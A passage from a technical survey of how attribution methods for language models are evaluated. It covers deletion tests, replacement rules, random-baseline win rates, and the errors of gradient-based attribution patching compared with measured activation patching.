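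Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scoring on answering questions that take several steps and on listing facts from a prompt. They used five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and replacement of whole sentences, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. In a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and tracks the probability of the original output, CAGE outperformed direct scoring in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on mathematical word problems with four models, by an average of 16 per cent.

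The consistency is good evidence that indirect influence matters, but the 40 comparisons are not independent. Half come from two measures of the same kind of deletion test, and the five methods share models and examples. Some wins are substantial, such as 0.319 against 0.448 (lower is better), but others are negligible, such as 0.184 against 0.185, where the standard deviation between examples is 0.10.

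The result also depends on which text the probability covers. If it includes the intermediate steps, removing the sentence about the boxes lowers the probability by making "3 × 4 = 12" unlikely, and a method that gives credit for those steps will almost automatically score best because of how the test is designed. The probability of the original text also doesn't show what the model would have written instead. Changing 4 apples to 5 and letting the model solve the problem again would measure the indirect influence more directly.

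In a separate test on the word problems, Walker and Ewetz inserted unrelated sentences and counted how many relevant sentences received a score within 50 per cent of an equal share. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40 per cent. This measure rewards evenness more than accuracy. In their example, relevant and unrelated sentences alternate, so a map that gave every sentence the same score would get a perfect result.

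CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which discards the influence of anything that made the output less likely, as negations often do. Walker and Ewetz report that keeping negative values made the results worse, and they describe the graph as a structured abstraction, distinct from the model's internal computation. In one example, the model listed facts 2, 3 and 5 from a prompt, and CAGE gave fact 2 some influence on the later choices. They take this to mean that the model kept track of what it had already listed. But the formula passes influence to fact 2 whenever a later sentence has a positive link to the sentence that copied fact 2, whatever the reason for the link.

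The same problem arises when a user supplies documents and wants to know which passage an answer relied on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite, a well-known method for this, in 2024. Like LIME, it fits a simpler surrogate model. Walker and Ewetz found that CAGE outperformed direct scoring, but they did not compare it with surrogate methods, so their results don't show which approach is better at finding the passage.

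### How neighbouring scores affect readers

Readers can misjudge even a correct score because of the scores around it. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed people 150 Wikipedia sentences with words coloured by importance. The participants believed that a model had judged whether each sentence was a fact, and they rated how important one word had been to that judgement on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random for 64 participants and came from SHAP scores for the other 36.

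Readers' ratings of a word depended on its neighbours' colours as well as its own, though ideally only its own would matter. With random colours, a strongly coloured left neighbour raised a word's rating if the two formed a common phrase, such as "New York", while a strongly coloured unrelated neighbour lowered it. Since the colours were random, these effects must have come from the readers. When the colours showed SHAP scores, neighbours again affected the ratings, but within common phrases the effect came from the right neighbour. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because SHAP scores depend on one another.

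The ratings also varied with a word's length and capitalisation, as an earlier study had found. The participants were English-speaking crowd workers looking at one kind of display, and Jacovi and colleagues present the results only as proof that such effects exist. They question whether explanations of text should keep assigning importance word by word, since people read in phrases.

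## Deletion tests on language models and the choice of replacement

Most evaluations of attribution on language models remove words in order of their scores and measure how much the output changes, without using a planted answer or a human reader. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a sentiment model that assigns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being a positive review. The probability is 0.50 for an empty input and 0.72 for "gorgeous seductive" alone. The table gives plausible values for the other steps of a deletion test.

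| Words removed | Highest score first | Output | Lowest score first | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a gorgeous witty seductive movie | 0.78 | a gorgeous witty seductive movie | 0.78 |
| 1 | a witty seductive movie | 0.70 | gorgeous witty seductive movie | 0.78 |
| 2 | a witty movie | 0.60 | gorgeous witty seductive | 0.77 |
| 3 | a movie | 0.52 | gorgeous seductive | 0.72 |
| 4 | a | 0.51 | gorgeous | 0.64 |
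| 5 | (empty) | 0.50 | (empty) | 0.50 |

The method behind this table ranks "gorgeous" first, then "seductive", "witty", "movie" and "a". Removing words in that order lowers the output by 0.21 on average over the five steps, while the reverse order lowers it by 0.10. A larger average drop gives the method a better score on this test.

### What the measures reward

The ERASER benchmark made two simpler measures standard. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the top-scored words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after removing all the other words, so lower is better. For the top two words in the example, comprehensiveness is 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18 and sufficiency is 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06.

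The two measures can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and either word alone is enough to produce the model's prediction. An explanation that selects only "superb" scores 0 on both measures. That is a perfect score for sufficiency, because the explanation includes enough evidence for the prediction, but the worst plausible score for comprehensiveness, because it leaves out "brilliant".

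Both depend only on which words rank highest. Infidelity also checks the size of the scores. It removes many random sets of words $R$ and averages the squared difference between the predicted and the actual change:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in R}\phi_i-\big(f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R})\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without $R$. If "gorgeous" scores 0.10 and "seductive" 0.09, the predicted drop for the pair is 0.19, close to the actual 0.18. Multiplying every score by ten leaves comprehensiveness and sufficiency unchanged, but the predicted drop becomes 1.9, which is impossible for a probability.

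Ancona and colleagues compare the summed scores of random sets of parts with the effect of removing each set. The comparison is based on a property called sensitivity-n, which requires the two to be equal for every set of $n$ parts. No method can achieve this for every $n$ unless the parts contribute independently, so researchers usually report the correlation between the two. The correlation is higher when the scores predict joint effects better, but it doesn't depend on their overall scale.

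Maximum sensitivity involves no removal at all. It is the largest change in the scores when the input moves by at most a small distance $r$:

$$\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\phi(y)-\phi(x)\rVert$$

Lower values are better on this measure, so it rewards stability. A method that gave every word the same score in every text would get a perfect zero, while a method that correctly followed an abrupt change in the model would do badly.

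### Lost information and strange inputs

"A witty movie" is an ordinary phrase, but "gorgeous seductive" is not, and a long review with four fifths of its words missing resembles nothing in the model's training data. The output may change because the model has lost information or because it handles such a text erratically. Let $\tilde x$ be a natural text that lacks the information in $R$. Then

$$f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R})=\big[f(x)-f(\tilde x)\big]+\big[f(\tilde x)-f(x_{\setminus R})\big]$$

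The first bracket is the effect of the lost information, and the second is the effect of the strangeness of the altered input. A deletion test measures only their sum. Basu and Chakraborty credit Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) with showing that the standard measures mix these two effects.

They propose comparing each explanation with random sets of the same number of words, because those damage the text too. An explanation's win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the output than the explanation does. In the example, the win rate for "gorgeous" and "seductive" is 92 per cent.

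A method can have a good raw score and still do badly in the comparison. In a separate experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed sentences, not words, from the reasoning that models had written before answering. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was only 19 per cent. Removing almost any sentence ruined the answer, so the high raw score was not evidence that the selected sentences mattered more than the others.

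Random sets don't remove the problem entirely. Deleting "the" and "of" breaks the grammar more than deleting two adjectives does, so the chosen set may leave a stranger or less strange text than the random sets do. Ties also count as losses, which lowers the win rate on short texts but hardly matters on longer ones. If a text has five words and two are kept, only ten sets are possible, so one random draw in ten repeats the chosen set. An explanation picked at random then wins 45 per cent of the time on average instead of 50.

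A deletion test also requires a model whose output changes when parts of the input are deleted. On the classifiers that Kamp and colleagues trained on random labels, comprehensiveness and sufficiency stayed near zero for every attribution method. Every method would therefore have looked excellent on sufficiency alone and useless on comprehensiveness alone. (The paper's text swaps the descriptions of the two measures, but its formulas follow the usual definitions.)

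### Deletion, masks and substitutes

The replacement rule determines what takes the place of the removed words. The next table shows the example with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" kept. The symbol □ is a mask token, which marks a missing word. The last row is an invented illustration.

| Replacement rule | Resulting text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | gorgeous seductive | shortens the text and breaks its grammar |
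| Mask tokens | □ gorgeous □ seductive □ | unfamiliar to models that never trained with masks |
| Words from other texts | gorgeous a seductive an | keeps familiar words but in a jumbled order |
| Language-model substitutes | the gorgeous and seductive photography | can put the removed meaning back |

BERT was trained on text with masks to fill in, but GPT-2 was not. On 100 short film reviews, Basu and Chakraborty found that GPT-2's attention weights, which describe how strongly the model draws on each word, had a win rate of 60 per cent with deletion and 13 per cent with either of two kinds of mask. The gradient's win rate fell from 53 to 22 per cent. They attribute these drops to degenerate outputs. But outputs that were equally bad for every set of words would give a win rate near 50 per cent, so the masks must have worsened results for the chosen words more than for random ones.

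The third rule, which they call retrieval infill, fills the gaps with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that indicate a label. They present it as closer to the training distribution than deletion. That is true of the text's length and vocabulary, but the infilled phrase "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive", which deletion produces.

Substitutes from a language model can produce a natural text. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the explained model itself to supply them. If $r$ is the model's response to a prompt $p$, the score of word $i$ is

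$$\phi_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_{w}B(w)\,P(r\mid p_{i\to w})}$$

where $p_{i\to w}$ is the prompt with $w$ in place of word $i$, and $B(w)$ is the probability of $w$ given the rest of the prompt. Language models predict only from left to right, so the method obtains $B(w)$ from Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of $w$ after the preceding words by the probability of the following words given $w$, and rescales the products to add up to 1.

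Suppose the model considers three words in place of "gorgeous":

| Substitute | $B(w)$ | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| sexy | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| smart | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| dull | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The average probability is 0.72, so "gorgeous" scores log(0.78/0.72), or about 0.08. Deleting the word lowers the probability to 0.70, which gives a score of log(0.78/0.70), or about 0.11. The substitutes give a lower score because "witty" and "seductive" already suggest a word of praise. In an extreme case, such as "York" after "New", the model would mostly put "York" back and the score would be close to zero, even if the answer depended heavily on the city.

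Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of replacement as a choice about what a part's absence means. One can draw the substitute from a reference distribution while ignoring the remaining parts, or draw it conditionally on them. The two methods agree only if the parts are statistically independent, which the words of a sentence are not. A score from conditional substitutes measures what a word adds beyond what its neighbours imply.

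Another approach changes the model instead of the text. F-Fidelity (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains the model further on altered inputs so that they are no longer unlike its training data. Basu and Chakraborty object that the test then evaluates a different model from the one in use.

### How much the replacement rule changes the result

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models judged short film reviews (SST-2) and long ones (IMDB), sorted news by topic (AG News), and decided how two sentences relate logically (e-SNLI). For 500 texts per dataset, the researchers scored the words by attention and by the gradient, kept the top 20 per cent, and compared the result with 50 random sets. The table shows some of the win rates.

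| Model and task | Scores | Deletion | Words from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentence pairs | attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentence pairs | gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sentence pairs | attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long reviews | attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| GPT-2, short reviews | attention | 60.6 | 52.4 |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention outperforms the gradient under deletion but trails it by 41 points under the other rule. Qwen's result on the same task hardly changes between the two rules.

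Over all 28 combinations of model and dataset for attention, the median gap between the two rules was about 3 points and only four gaps exceeded 9 points, so the largest gap is not typical. Basu and Chakraborty treat results above 55 per cent as positive evidence, and switching the rule moved five of the 28 across that line. Their data therefore support testing with two rules, but not the view that results under one rule are usually worthless.

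On long reviews, replacing words with words from other texts gave higher win rates than deleting them for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves the input too damaged. On short reviews, attention's win rate for GPT-2 also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 43 to 73 per cent across five wordings. The replacement rule caused a smaller spread in all but one case.

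They also report that explanations did worse than random under deletion in 18 of 56 combinations, 14 of them for the gradient. Half of the 18 were within 5 points of 50 per cent, which is about the margin of error, so the number of real failures is probably smaller. One of the clear failures was the phrase about the gorgeous movie, for which the gradient of Llama 3.1 ranked the first word, "a", highest and had a win rate of zero under both rules. Kamp and colleagues found a similar preference in ModernBERT.

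### Equalising how much text remains

Tests can also favour a method because of how many words it keeps. Zhao and Shan (2024) used a soft version of the deletion test that treats each score as a probability. It keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, and blanks the word's embedding otherwise. Let $H$ be the distance between the model's original output distribution and the one after a change. The two measures are

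$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;H_{\text{blank}}-H_{\text{kept}}\big)}{H_{\text{blank}}},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{H_{\text{removed}}}{H_{\text{blank}}}$$

where $H_{\text{blank}}$ is the distance after blanking the whole input, $H_{\text{kept}}$ the distance when high-scoring words tend to stay, and $H_{\text{removed}}$ the distance when they tend to go. The first measure corresponds to sufficiency and the second to comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both.

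*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows that a method with higher average scores keeps more words and so gets a better Soft-NS. These are its results for Llama 3.1 8B on long film reviews. Value Zeroing is a perturbation method that blanks each word's representation inside the model. Grad-ELLM, the study's own method, combines gradients with attention.

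| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat every established method in the comparison, which is strong evidence against the uncorrected measure. The study corrects this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed share $\pi$. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. The corrected measures average the results over values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

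The correction equalises the average number of words kept, but not how strongly the scores favour some words over others. Suppose a method gives five words the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so the test keeps two words on average. If every score is halved, the test keeps only one on average. The correction restores the average to two by using $\alpha\approx0.52$, which gives scores of 0.62, 0.53, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.21. The ranking is the same, but the test now keeps each of the two weakest words about twice as often as with the original scores. The scores therefore need a common scale before the correction, or an arbitrary change of units will affect the result.

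With the correction, random scores had the lowest average on the sufficiency measure for all three models tested (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B). They did much better on the comprehensiveness measure, where they beat integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient × input for Llama 3.1 70B. Removing scattered words at random may disrupt a text as much as removing the important ones.

Another result suggests that the output changes partly because the altered text is strange to the model. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the comprehensiveness measure for one model ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, depending on the method. A value above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the output more than blanking all of them, which lost information alone can hardly explain.

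Grad-ELLM had the best average on the comprehensiveness measure for all three models, but the researchers were testing their own method. They also used the same measures to choose how many layers it combines for each model and dataset. On the model with the extreme BoolQ values, the lead came entirely from that dataset. Grad-ELLM would rank fourth on the average of the other four datasets, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. No method was consistently best on the sufficiency measure.

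The study repeated the test with the attention patterns frozen at their values for the original text, so that removing a word changed only the content passing through the network. For one of the two smaller models, Value Zeroing then ranked first on comprehensiveness and Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of nine, counting random scores as one of the nine. A test's ranking of methods therefore depends both on what replaces the removed words and on whether the model can redirect its attention after the removal.

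### Two new methods and their own tests

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second derivatives to token attribution. Their score for token $i$ is

$$\phi_i=M_i\,\big(\tfrac12 S_i+\tfrac12 I_i\big)$$

where $M_i$ measures how much attention carries from the token to the predicted word, $S_i$ adds up the absolute second derivatives that involve the token, and $I_i$ measures how far the distribution over the next word shifts when a mask replaces the token. The second derivatives are there to detect influence where the gradient is zero. Their example is the flat part of a ReLU, where the new term would not help because second derivatives are zero there too.

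Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and it far outperformed nine other methods. On a test of long-range dependencies with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, HETA's Soft-NC was 10.3 and the next best was 2.05. Some of the reported Soft-NS values are negative, which the formula above does not allow, so they must have calculated that measure differently. Their comparison also doesn't equalise the number of retained words, so part of HETA's lead may come from the scale of its scores.

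Four of the methods compared with HETA also have exactly the same six results for Phi-3 as for Qwen 2.5, which is very unlikely for different models. HETA also scored highest in a test that placed an irrelevant story before the passage containing the answer. The result was the relevant words' share of the attribution score minus the story's share. The shares add up to 1, so the result should not exceed 1, but the reported values reach 5.1. The size of HETA's advantage remains uncertain until somebody repeats the experiments independently.

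Shilpika and colleagues compared their probabilistic scores with gradient × input, a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values, LIME, occlusion and ReAGent, a perturbation method by Zhao and Shan that replaces words with plausible alternatives. They evaluated the scores using infidelity, a deletion curve, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and report that theirs were better than or close to the others in most cases. This is weak evidence for a general advantage, because it comes from seven prompts and six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it runs the model once for every word in the vocabulary at each position, or about 50,000 times to score one word with GPT-2.

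Shilpika and colleagues tested one score more directly by replacing the token it was assigned to. Their prompt began with "Passage:" and asked when the Cassini probe was launched. Llama 3.2 1B gave a muddled answer. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, which means that this answer would have been more probable with other tokens there. They replaced it with the model's preferred token, which turned the word into "Passentence", and the model then replied coherently that the answer was 1997. The token did affect the response, as its score indicated, but the score could not have been used to predict the new response.

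### Whether deletion tests favour perturbation methods

Occlusion and deletion tests both measure how a model's output changes when words are replaced. If they use the same replacement rule and the test removes one word, then by definition no method can score higher than occlusion. One can also search directly for the explanation that scores best on the test. In the five-word example, trying all ten pairs of words finds the pair with the highest comprehensiveness. Because the pair was chosen for its score, that score is not independent evidence that the explanation is right.

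The new methods have a version of this problem. HETA contains a masking term, and Pramanik and colleagues evaluate it by blanking words. Shilpika and colleagues score words by replacing them, and they also replace words to compute their deletion curve.

The usual reply is that the effect of removal is what users want to know. Somebody whose post a classifier has blocked may want to know whether it would have passed without a certain word. Occlusion measures this directly, and a gradient that predicts the wrong result has failed, even if it accurately describes the effect of tiny changes to the word's embedding. On this view, the resemblance between occlusion and the deletion test is no reason for suspicion, because both measure the effect of interest.

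The reply is sound when the test removes words the way the user has in mind. A person would edit the post into another readable sentence, not blank an embedding or leave a string of disconnected words. The reply also covers only the removals the method has measured. Most deletion tests remove many words at once, but occluding one word at a time can miss words that substitute for each other, just as occluding small patches can miss pixels that do.

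Perturbation methods do not always perform best on language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* includes an ordinary deletion test on three classification datasets. The test removes 5 per cent of the tokens at a time and records how often the predicted class changes, with a higher rate being better.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
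|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.302 |
| Gradient × input | 0.265 | 0.260 |
| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.233 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.238 |

The researchers argue that Value Zeroing should in theory set the upper limit when the test measures changes in probability, because it directly measures the effect of blanking a word. This holds if the test removes a single word in the same way, but not if it removes many together. Value Zeroing ranked first among these methods on Llama and second on Mistral, but gradient × input beat it on BoolQ with both models. ReAGent, another perturbation method, did no better than random. Unlike the test, it replaces words with plausible alternatives, but the researchers also ran it with reduced settings to save time.

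Basu and Chakraborty found a similarly mixed pattern with BERT. On short reviews, the top words from LIME preserved 62 per cent of the prediction and those from the gradient preserved 39 per cent. On long reviews, the figures were 18 per cent for LIME and 52 per cent for the gradient. This reversal suggests that deletion tests do not simply favour perturbation methods such as LIME. On the long reviews, LIME may have had too few perturbed copies to score hundreds of words.

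HETA's masking term doesn't explain its results either. When Pramanik and colleagues tested each component alone, masking had the lowest average Soft-NC at 2.2, compared with 2.9 for second derivatives and 3.1 for attention flow. The full method scored 9.8. These figures are open to the same doubts as the rest of that comparison.

The circularity objection is therefore strongest when the winning method alters the input in the same way as the test. Changing the test's replacement rule is a practical check. The gradient's win rate for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs held up after that change, but attention's did not, so only the gradient's result is good evidence that the method found words the model relied on.

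## Gradient estimates against measured replacements inside language models

Studies of the internal components of language models compare gradient and perturbation scores more directly than deletion tests do. Researchers choose one replacement, estimate its effect with a gradient, then make the replacement and measure the effect. Because both numbers describe the same replacement, a gap between them can't come from a different baseline or replacement rule. The scores are for attention heads and neurons rather than words, but the same mathematics applies to a word's embedding.

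### Patching a name-swap prompt

A language model should continue the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Swapping the names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer becomes "John". An attention head is a unit that copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The aim is to find out how much one head contributes to the target, which is the log probability of "Mary" after the first prompt.

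Activation patching runs the model on both prompts and saves the head's output each time. It then reruns the first prompt with the head's output replaced by the one from the second, recomputes everything downstream and records the change in the target. If the log probability falls by 0.7, the replacement has roughly halved the probability of "Mary". This is occlusion applied inside the network, with the head's output on the second prompt as the baseline.

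Every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a much faster linear approximation. Let $a$ be the head's output on the first prompt, $a+\delta$ its output on the second, and $M$ the target as a function of that output. Attribution patching estimates the measured effect as

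$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\;\approx\;\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

Suppose the head's output consists of two numbers that change by $\delta=(-0.5,\,1)$, and the gradient is $(0.4,\,-0.3)$. The estimated change is $-0.2-0.3=-0.5$, a smaller fall than the measured 0.7. Apart from the sign, the estimate is gradient × input with a nonzero baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components at once.

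### Deriving the error

The error follows from expanding the target along the straight line from $a$ to $a+\delta$. Let $m(t)=M(a+t\delta)$. Its first derivative at $t=0$ is $\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$, and its second is $\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$. Taylor's theorem then gives

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\Phi$$

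The gradient estimate is the first term on the right, so its error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ plus a remainder $\Phi$. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects the estimate by adding the second term. It also proposes a version that divides the replacement into $K$ equal steps and applies the corrected formula at each one, which shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$. The table shows what the corrections do to four simple functions.

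| Target | Replacement | Measured | Gradient | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2$ | 1 to 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| $a^3$ | 1 to 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 6.96 |
| $1-e^{-a}$ | 0 to 3 | 0.95 | 3 | −1.50 | 0.88 |
| $1/(1+e^{-a})$ | 6 to −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.92 |

For $a^2$, the gradient and second derivative at 1 are both 2, so the correction adds $\tfrac12\times2\times1^2=1$ and gives exactly 3. For the cubic, the corrected estimate is off by 1, and taking five steps reduces the error to 1/25. The function in the third row flattens out, so the gradient overestimates the change, but a single correction subtracts too much and makes the estimate less accurate. The last function starts on a flat stretch, where the slope and curvature can't be used to predict how far the output will fall.

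### False negatives in the first systematic study

The last row represents a problem that Kramár and colleagues found in 2024. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and the softmax function converts the results into attention weights that add up to 1. When only one key varies, its weight follows the S-shaped curve in that row. A head that gives a position 99.8 per cent of its attention is on the flat part, so the gradient is close to zero and greatly underestimates the effect of a replacement that cuts the weight to 12 per cent.

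When queries or keys are replaced, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that. In the example, recomputing gives the correct change of −0.88 in the weight. They then multiply this change by the gradient of the target with respect to that weight. The fix takes less computation than two forward passes. It accounted for most of the improvement over plain attribution patching for attention components in Pythia-12B on one pair of prompts.

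They also found false negatives when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose replacing a component raises the target by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by a quarter, the estimate is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. To reduce such errors, they block the gradient through each layer in turn and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 12-layer model, the component would then score 1/11, or about 0.09, which is still below the true effect of 0.2. This method requires one backward pass per layer.

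The evidence for cancellation is less complete. Of three neurons whose estimates improved drastically with this remedy, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if there was cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

These misses matter because researchers rank all components by gradient estimate and then measure only the ones at the top. This catches overestimates but leaves components with falsely low estimates unchecked. Kramár and colleagues suggest replacing random groups of the remaining components to check whether any are important. Despite the misses, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than every alternative they tested, and AtP\*, the version with both fixes, did better still.

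### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang compared estimated and measured effects for attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used the name task, a task where the model should give a later second year ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17"), and a task where it completes factual statements. In the year and fact tasks, they replaced one word of the prompt with a random token. The next table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. For the last column, they averaged ten gradients along the path of the replacement, as integrated gradients does, but moved only one head at a time.

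| Model and task | Gradient | One correction | Five steps | Ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
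| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |

For three of the four models tested on the name task, five steps remove most of the error. For Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubles the error, as in the example of the function that flattens out.

Zhang and Wang claim that one correction reduces this error by 72 to 90 per cent on attention heads, but in their table the reduction is 34 per cent for GPT-2 on names and 4 per cent for Pythia-410M on facts. The claimed figures match a separate set of results, which are medians over all heads. The median error there was only 4 to 7 per cent before correction, and it reflects the typical head, so it is a poor guide to the few that matter most. The largest reduction in the main table, from 7.41 to 0.62 per cent for Gemma 2 2B on years, is also doubtful because, according to a footnote, the task needs each two-digit number to be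 a single token and Gemma's tokeniser splits them.

In the results for facts, the five-step correction and the average of ten gradients have nearly the same error for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-410M, and both remain far from the measured effect. This is strange because averaging enough gradients along a path must give the measured effect. More gradients didn't help on Pythia-410M's name task either, where the error was 17.26 per cent with 10 gradients and 18.47 per cent with 35. The calculations have probably converged on a value that differs from the measured one, perhaps because the estimate and the measurement didn't make exactly the same replacement. Until somebody explains the difference, these rows are weak evidence about how inaccurate gradient estimates are.

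### A head that the gradient misses

The twelfth head in GPT-2's fifth layer helps with the name task by detecting repeated names. Its measured effect is 0.765, which ranks 7th among the model's 144 heads. Its gradient estimate is only 0.174, which ranks 27th, so a researcher who measured only the 20 heads with the highest estimates would have missed it. One correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

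Zhang and Wang chose this model and task as a case where they expected small errors, so a low average error can hide a serious mistake about one component. A modest overall score can also hide accurate identification of the top heads. Correcting every head brought all of the true top 20 into the estimated top 20, up from 95 per cent, but left the rank correlation over all heads at 0.57.

To find such heads without measuring them, they divide the size of the correction by the size of the estimate:

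$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta|}$$

For the repeated-name head, the ratio is $(0.404-0.174)/0.174=1.32$, above the suggested limit of 0.3. In a test on Pythia-410M, this limit flagged 40 per cent of components and caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that wrong, so a flag is a reason to measure a component rather than dismiss its score. The ratio can be useful even where the correction fails. In the attention example, the corrected estimate is still far too small, but the ratio is about 4, which exceeds the limit.

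### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from how later layers respond to a replacement rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. Their main evidence is that errors for neurons rose above 750 per cent when they tried to correct the estimates using only the curvature of a neuron's activation function $f$, as $\tfrac12 f''(z)\,\delta^2$ for an input $z$.

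This correction was bound to fail. If $y=f(z)$ is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2}=\frac{dM}{dy}\,f''(z)+\frac{d^2M}{dy^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

The attempted correction leaves out the factor $dM/dy$, the effect of the neuron on the target, so its failure doesn't show that the neuron's own curvature is unimportant. Another of the paper's results suggests that this curvature matters. On Pythia-410M, the median error was 35 per cent for replacing the inputs of neurons and 4 per cent for replacing their outputs, and only the activation function lies between the two.

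The way they compute the correction also causes a problem. To make it practical on large models, they describe calculating $H\delta$ for all components together and then reading off each component's share. But this share includes interactions with every other component, whereas the measured effect comes from replacing one component alone. For example, if $M=a_1a_2$ at (2, 3) and the replacement values are both zero, replacing $a_1$ alone changes the output by −6, which the gradient estimates exactly. The joint calculation adds $\tfrac12\times(-2)\times(-3)=3$, which changes the correct estimate to −3.

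### Changing the backward pass

Two methods from 2025 modify the gradient calculation itself. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show that gradients and measured replacements can agree and still miss a component that matters. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information. Suppressing either position shifts all the attention to the other, and the head's output doesn't change. For an attention score $a_j$, the gradient of the output $z$ is

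$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_k s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the attention weight of position $k$ and $g_k$ is the output's derivative with respect to that weight. The two positions have the same $g$, and the others have almost no weight, so the gradient is close to zero as well. Only suppressing both positions reveals their influence.

Their method, GIM, estimates such joint effects by flattening the attention weights during the backward pass. If the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and $g$ is 1 for the first two positions and 0 for the third, the formula gives each of the first two a gradient of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

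GIM also corrects double counting that occurs because queries and keys depend on the same input $X$. In an example by Edin and colleagues, the query is $4X$, the key is $5X$ and their product at $X=3$ is 180. Setting $X$ to zero reduces the product by 180, but gradient × input gives 360 because it counts the whole change once through the query and once through the key. GIM halves the gradient at such products, which gives the correct value of 180 in this example.

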